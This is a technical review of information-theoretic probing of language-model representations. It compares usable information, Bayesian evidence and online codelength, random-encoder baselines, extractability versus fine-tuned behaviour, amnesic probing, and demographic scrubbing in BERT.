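Usable information ignores how many labels the probe needs, and Pareto curves usually hold the number fixed. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make it part of the definition. Their predictor starts with a prior over the probe's weights and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N. The information it can then extract is

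I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N),

where each term is the updated predictor's expected log loss on new data, without and with the representation. Plotted against N, this is a learning curve. Under suitable conditions, it approaches usable information as N grows, or mutual information if the true distribution is among those the predictor considers. It can also be negative. When labels were very scarce, BERT's long vectors led the predictor to overfit, and it did worse than with tag frequencies alone.

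Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, reduce the data to one number. They ask how probable the observed labels were before the probe had seen any of them. For a representation R and a probe specification P, which fixes an architecture and a prior over its weights θ, the evidence is

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

A very simple probe gives the labels a low probability because none of its weight settings fits them. An overly flexible probe spreads its probability over many sets of labels, so the observed set gets little. Immer and colleagues compute this probability, called the evidence, for a range of probe specifications and score each representation by the highest value. They call this score the representation's inductive bias for the task, meaning how strongly it predisposes a probe towards the right answers.

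#### How evidence relates to codelength

The evidence is a product of predictions, each conditional on the labels before it:

−log₂ p(labels | R, P) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples, P).

This is the length of an online code that sends one label at a time and updates a Bayesian predictor after each. The variational code has a similarly direct connection. For the same prior,

L_var = −log₂ p(labels | R, P) + KL(β ‖ posterior),

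where the posterior is the exact distribution over the weights given the labels. The variational code is therefore never shorter than −log₂ evidence, and the excess is the price of approximating the posterior with β. Evidence also depends on dataset size in the same way as codelength.

Immer and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but choose the probe differently. Voita and Titov use the same initial probe for both encoders, whereas Immer and colleagues select the probe that best suits each representation. They choose from a linear probe and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and adjust the weight decay for each, which corresponds to a prior that keeps the weights closer to zero.

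This could shorten a random encoder's code considerably, given how much the training procedure mattered for random ELMo. But a pretrained encoder could also benefit, for example by needing only a linear probe when labels are scarce, so the ratio between the two codelengths could move either way.

To decode the labels, Bob would also need to know which specification Alice chose. Naming one of three architectures takes less than 2 bits. The weight-decay settings take more, but probably not enough to matter when there is one per layer. But in one additional analysis, Immer and colleagues fit a separate setting for every weight. A linear probe for 15 tags on BERT's vectors has more than 11,000 weights, and sending a setting for each could take thousands of bits that the maximised evidence leaves out.

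They also use the Laplace approximation, which estimates the integral by fitting a bell-shaped distribution around the best weights. The result can be higher or lower than the true evidence, whereas the online and variational codelengths are upper bounds that a sender could in principle achieve.

#### The random vectors in the experiments

On 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found higher evidence for random representations than for pretrained ones. They present this as a solution to the puzzle of random encoders that match trained ones. But their random representation is a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, so it contains no information about the sentence. The best probe for it was always linear, and they suspect that this probe predicted the most common label.

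Zhang and Bowman's random encoder is very different, because its vectors preserve the words and their neighbours. Immer and colleagues write that random representations encode no linguistic property by construction, which is true of their own vectors but not of Zhang and Bowman's. They also attribute the high scores of Zhang and Bowman's encoder to overfitting, but those scores came from test sentences, and overfitting to the training sentences would normally lower them.

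The closest equivalent to a random encoder in these experiments is a fixed random vector for each distinct word. These vectors had higher evidence than the uninformative vectors, as expected, but they do not depend on context. An untrained network might do better, and the experiments do not show how close it would come to BERT.

Among pretrained representations, non-contextual ones sometimes had higher evidence than contextual ones. FastText had higher evidence than BERT for predicting tense and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish. BERT was better at labelling grammatical relations in every language tested.

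### Where the rankings diverge

None of these experiments applied several of the measures to both a pretrained encoder and a copy with random weights, so the example below is invented to show how the measures could disagree. Suppose the labels have an entropy of 3.6 bits and pretraining discarded a little relevant information. With a large probe, the loss approaches 0.12 bits per label for the pretrained encoder and 0.10 for the random one, and learning adds 1,000 and 10,000 bits to their respective description lengths. With a linear probe, the loss approaches 0.15 and 0.60 bits per label, and learning adds 500 and 2,000 bits. All the probes have finished learning by 10,000 labels.

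| Measure | Pretrained | Random | Better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable information, linear probe, bits per label | 3.45 | 3.00 | Pretrained |
| Usable information, large probe, bits per label | 3.48 | 3.50 | Random |
| Codelength, large probe, 10,000 labels | 2,200 | 11,000 | Pretrained |
| Codelength, better of the two probes, 10,000 labels | 2,000 | 8,000 | Pretrained |
| Codelength, large probe, 1,000,000 labels | 121,000 | 110,000 | Random |

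With the large probe, the random encoder has slightly more usable information, which depends only on the final losses. The pretrained encoder has the shorter codelength until there are 450,000 labels, when the random encoder's lower final loss has offset the 9,000 extra bits added while its probe was learning.

Immer and colleagues choose the better probe for each encoder. Under this rule, the linear probe is chosen for both encoders at 10,000 labels, which reduces the random encoder's disadvantage from a factor of 5 to a factor of 4. At a million labels, the large probe is chosen for both, and the random encoder has the shorter code.

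## Does easier extraction show what the encoder learned or what it uses?

If the labels take fewer bits to send with a pretrained encoder than with a randomly initialized copy, pretraining probably made the property easier to extract. The encoder may still represent something correlated with the property rather than the property itself, and the shorter description is even weaker evidence that the encoder's own predictions depend on the property. Experiments on the link between ease of extraction and behaviour have given conflicting results.

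### Three claims that a short code might support

Suppose that a probe encodes the tense of each sentence in far fewer bits with a pretrained encoder than with a random one.

The most modest conclusion is that pretraining made tense easier to extract. The comparison tests this directly, because the two encoders differ only in their weights. Testing several sets of random weights and varying the amount of pretraining both make the conclusion safer. Zhang and colleagues found that about 10 million words of pretraining were enough for 90 per cent of the improvement on syntactic tasks. An unlucky draw of random weights could not produce this gradual effect.

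The stronger conclusion that the encoder represents tense needs more evidence, because the vectors might instead record a cue that usually goes with tense, such as whether the sentence contains "yesterday". As with Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, comparison with a random encoder can't rule this out, because pretraining may have made the cue easier to extract too. Telling the two apart requires sentences in which the cue and the tense don't match, such as "Yesterday's news is boring", which contains "yesterday" but is in the present tense.

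The strongest conclusion would be that the encoder's predictions depend on tense. Comparing it with the random encoder can't support this, because codelength depends on the vectors, the labels and the probe, and not on what the rest of the network does with the vectors. If we appended a number to every vector, 1 for past tense and 0 for present, and didn't connect it to later layers, a probe could learn tense from a handful of examples, but the network's predictions wouldn't change.

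### Does extractability predict what a fine-tuned model relies on?

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT. Probes recover who did what to whom from its vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy. But after fine-tuning on natural language inference, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words.

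They suspected that a model tends to use whichever feature is easier to extract, unless its training data contain enough evidence against that feature. To test this, they paired a target feature, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. In one pair, the model must classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious feature and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

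Lovering and colleagues tested 20 such pairs. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, so that either feature predicted the label perfectly. They then added sentences with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0 to 50 per cent. For each pair, they averaged the model's F-score over all the rates and types of test sentence. A high average means that the model learned to use the target feature even with little evidence against the spurious one.

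They measured extractability with the online code, mainly as the spurious feature's codelength divided by the target feature's. The table gives the rank correlation between several such measures and the average F-score, where 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means no relationship. T5 and GPT-2 are pretrained language models, and the last row is an LSTM whose only pretrained part is its GloVe word vectors.

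| Model | Target codelength | Spurious codelength | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The four pretrained language models adopted the target feature more readily when it was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. Relative extractability usually predicted this better than either feature's codelength alone, though for T5 the target's codelength was the best predictor.

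The LSTM's correlations are weak, but it could learn only 11 of the 20 pairs, and for most of those it needed the highest rate of contradicting sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues instead summarised behaviour by the lowest rate at which the F-score exceeded 0.99. By that measure, the LSTM's correlation was a moderate −0.58, negative because an easier target needs less evidence.

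The effect was most extreme in an experiment with number sequences. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, which took 0.3 kilobits, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the training sequences contradicted the spurious feature. But when the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took 398 kilobits, the network still relied on the spurious feature even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

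These results support a link between ease of learning and behaviour, but they don't directly validate codelengths from frozen encoders. Lovering and colleagues froze no weights when computing codelengths, so they measured how easily the whole network learns a feature. For the sentence experiments, they estimated the target's codelength by training the network to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction when its training data includes contradicting sentences. Some of the correlation may therefore arise only because a network that learns a distinction quickly in one training run also learns it quickly in another.

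They say a model "uses" a feature when its predictions are consistent with that feature, and they acknowledge that they have not shown a causal relationship. They suggest testing for one by training the model on a related task to change a feature's extractability before fine-tuning the model. Their results come from models fine-tuned on a new task, so they provide little evidence about which properties BERT relied on for its original word predictions.

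*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning. It used GPT-2 on sentiment and toxicity tasks, with feature pairs whose codelength ratios ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. Each codelength was averaged over five seeds.

However, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that shortcuts became easier to extract from a model's vectors after the model was trained not to rely on them. One such shortcut is treating negation words as a sign of contradiction. The result held for a linear probe under both accuracy and the online code, so a shorter codelength does not by itself show that a model relies more on a feature. A model may need to detect a shortcut in order to discount it, which would explain why extractability can rise as reliance falls.

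### Properties that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether an encoder drops a property that its training task does not require. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, using only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help the encoder choose between the labels. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of the ordinary data.

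A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences. With LSTM encoders that average their states over the sentence, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time for the encoder that never needed tense and 82.9 per cent for the one that did. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe's training and test sets had no tense-marked words in common, so it could not have memorised the answers.

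Most of the information about tense came from the GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent. Their rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the standard tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the restricted data.

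Ravichander and colleagues avoided that weakness with a synthetic task, in which the encoder had to help decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random later position in half the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Encoders with fewer hidden units retained less information about the c but were equally accurate on the main task.

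An untrained encoder would be a useful baseline here. Zhang and Bowman found that untrained LSTMs preserve a good deal of information about nearby words, so the c might be just as easy to detect before training. In that case, the architecture would explain the probe's success, and comparing codelengths for the trained and untrained encoders would keep us from crediting that success to training.

The comparison would not solve the problem for tense, because the GloVe vectors make tense easier to read than random vectors do. Ravichander and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the two encoders with nearly equal scores might have had different codelengths. But a short code would not show that an encoder needed tense for inference. The encoder trained only on past-tense sentences could have a short code for tense because its word vectors already encoded tense from their training on other text.

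### Removing a property and watching the predictions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested dependence more directly in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors and measured how much its word predictions changed. To remove the property, they repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict it and projected out the directions the classifier used. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

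Codelength might correlate with these effects better than accuracy does, but a limited search found no study that tested this. There is no general reason to expect a better correlation, because the number that encodes tense but has no connection to later layers would give a very short code even though removing it would have no effect.

Deleting the directions that predict tense may also delete other information stored in them, so worse predictions don't prove that tense itself mattered. The deletion could also be incomplete, leaving tense in a form that the linear classifiers miss.

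Training an encoder to hide a property gives weaker but still useful evidence. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model keeps its accuracy after suppressing a property, it does not need that property for the task, whereas a drop in accuracy proves little. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to detect whether tweets mention another user while hiding the tweet author's gender. The F1 score of a gender probe fell from 68.6 to 48.6, where guessing gives 50, while the score for detecting mentions stayed at 89.7. The task therefore does not seem to require gender, though the original model may still have used it.

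### How much of the random encoder's cost comes from optimisation?

Some of the random encoder's extra bits could arise because the optimiser works poorly on its vectors, even if the property is otherwise no harder to read from them.

The length of the vectors is the simplest example. Suppose that a linear probe with weights w gives each vector x a score w · x and trains by gradient descent. After one step on a vector x, the score of another vector x′ changes by

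−η g (x · x′),

where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the score of x. Multiplying every vector by c multiplies this change by c². If a random encoder's vectors are a tenth as long, the probe starts out learning 100 times more slowly. Larger weights can eventually make up for this, but if training stops early or penalises large weights, the code gets longer. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight reduce the effect without necessarily removing it.

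Vectors can also vary much more in some directions than in others. If the spread is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain gradient descent learns from the second about 10,000 times more slowly. Raising the learning rate for the whole probe doesn't help, because training soon becomes unstable in the first direction.

Whitening the vectors would test for this problem. It rotates and stretches them so that their variance is the same in every direction. If the original vectors vary in every direction, whitening is reversible, so it changes neither their total information nor the best loss an unrestricted linear probe can reach. Any change in a linear probe's codelength would therefore come from how the probe learns. Bob already has all the vectors and could whiten them himself, so whitening would add nothing to the message.

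If whitening removed most of the gap between the encoders, pretraining would have helped the probe mainly by producing better-scaled vectors rather than through anything specific to the property. The gap could also grow, because whitening amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, and a probe with few labels may overfit to them. A fair comparison would try several scalings and learning rates for each encoder and add the few bits needed to identify the best combination to its description length.

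A limited search found no study that rescaled or whitened the vectors of a pretrained encoder and its random copy before computing codelengths. The evidence that optimisation matters is indirect. For example, Voita and Titov's ordinary and variational probes reach different accuracies on random ELMo.

Some codelengths in Lovering and colleagues' number experiment are longer than the uniform code, a clear sign of trouble in training. With 200,000 sequences and two labels, the uniform code takes 200 kilobits, but the code for whether the first and last numbers match took 398 kilobits. Lovering and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting on the early blocks. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* gives 1 as the lowest possible compression, but here it is about 0.5. A code that long reflects confident wrong predictions. When two features both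 take more bits than guessing, their codelengths can't show how much harder one is to extract than the other.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Someone choosing an encoder when labels are expensive needs to know how well the probe performs with the number of labels they can afford. If a hospital can pay doctors to label 500 records, it should compare encoders at 500 labels. Codelength also includes the losses on all the earlier blocks, which matter in practice only if the system has to make predictions while the labels are still arriving.

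A test of privacy should use a different measure if the person trying to recover a private attribute has plenty of labelled data. It should measure how well that person can eventually predict the attribute, because needing many examples hardly hinders them.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report both F1 and online codelength for their method of hiding demographic attributes. A small network called the scrubber transforms BERT's vectors, and they train another network to predict the attribute from the transformed vectors. They train the scrubber and BERT together to make that prediction fail while keeping the information that the main task needs. A separate probe then measures how much information about the attribute remains, with lower F1 and longer codes indicating better protection. For the tweets, the attributes are the author's age group and gender, with two classes each.

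| Vectors | Age, F1 | Age, codelength | Gender, F1 | Gender, codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 57.7 | 302.0 | 60.9 | 300.5 |
| BERT trained on the task only | 59.0 | 295.4 | 68.6 | 267.6 |
| BERT trained with the scrubber | 62.4 | 302.8 | 62.3 | 304.2 |
| Scrubber output | 50.5 | 315.1 | 48.6 | 313.9 |

The scrubber's output gives the best protection by both code length and probe F1. But the two measures give conflicting results on whether BERT's own vectors reveal less about age after training with the scrubber. Their code is longer than for BERT trained on the task only (302.8 against 295.4), which suggests better protection, but the probe's F1 is also higher (62.4 against 59.0), which suggests worse protection. Someone with as much labelled data as the probe had could predict age better from the vectors trained with the scrubber, despite their longer code.

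These codelengths also appear to be longer than the uniform code, which takes 160 kilobits for a two-class attribute because the training set has 160,000 tweets. If the table's figures are in kilobits, all of them are well above 160, and those for the scrubber's output are almost twice that. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a standard software package's default classifier settings, and the extra length probably comes from overconfident mistakes. An attacker could correct that overconfidence, so the extra length offers no protection.

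An F1 score near 50 doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a stronger probe might do better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite Elazar and Goldberg's earlier finding that a newly trained classifier could recover an attribute even when the network used during training could only guess it. A privacy test should therefore report the best result from a range of probes trained on as much data as an attacker might have.

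The same experiments show that we can infer little about why an attribute is in an encoder's representations from how easily a probe can read it. Training BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets raised a probe's F1 for the tweet author's race from 74.3 to 81.7. Training it to classify biographies by occupation lowered the F1 for gender from 99.2 to 62.3. Neither result shows whether the model used the attribute to make its predictions.

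### Codelength on larger language models

Researchers still used probe codelength in 2025 and 2026, but rarely to compare large pretrained encoders with random ones. Van der Wal and colleagues probed Pythia models with at most 410 million parameters. Sun and colleagues studied larger models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but used codelength to evaluate explanations of a model's answers rather than its internal vectors.

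Their labels recorded the model's own behaviour, so a short code means that the explanation helps to predict what the model did. This bears more directly on what the model uses than predicting a human annotator's label would. They also computed mutual information, which they considered more prone to overfitting, and it showed similar trends. The prediction could still rest on a correlation, so a short code does not prove that the highlighted words caused the answer.

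A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that disputes the use of probe codelength on large language models.
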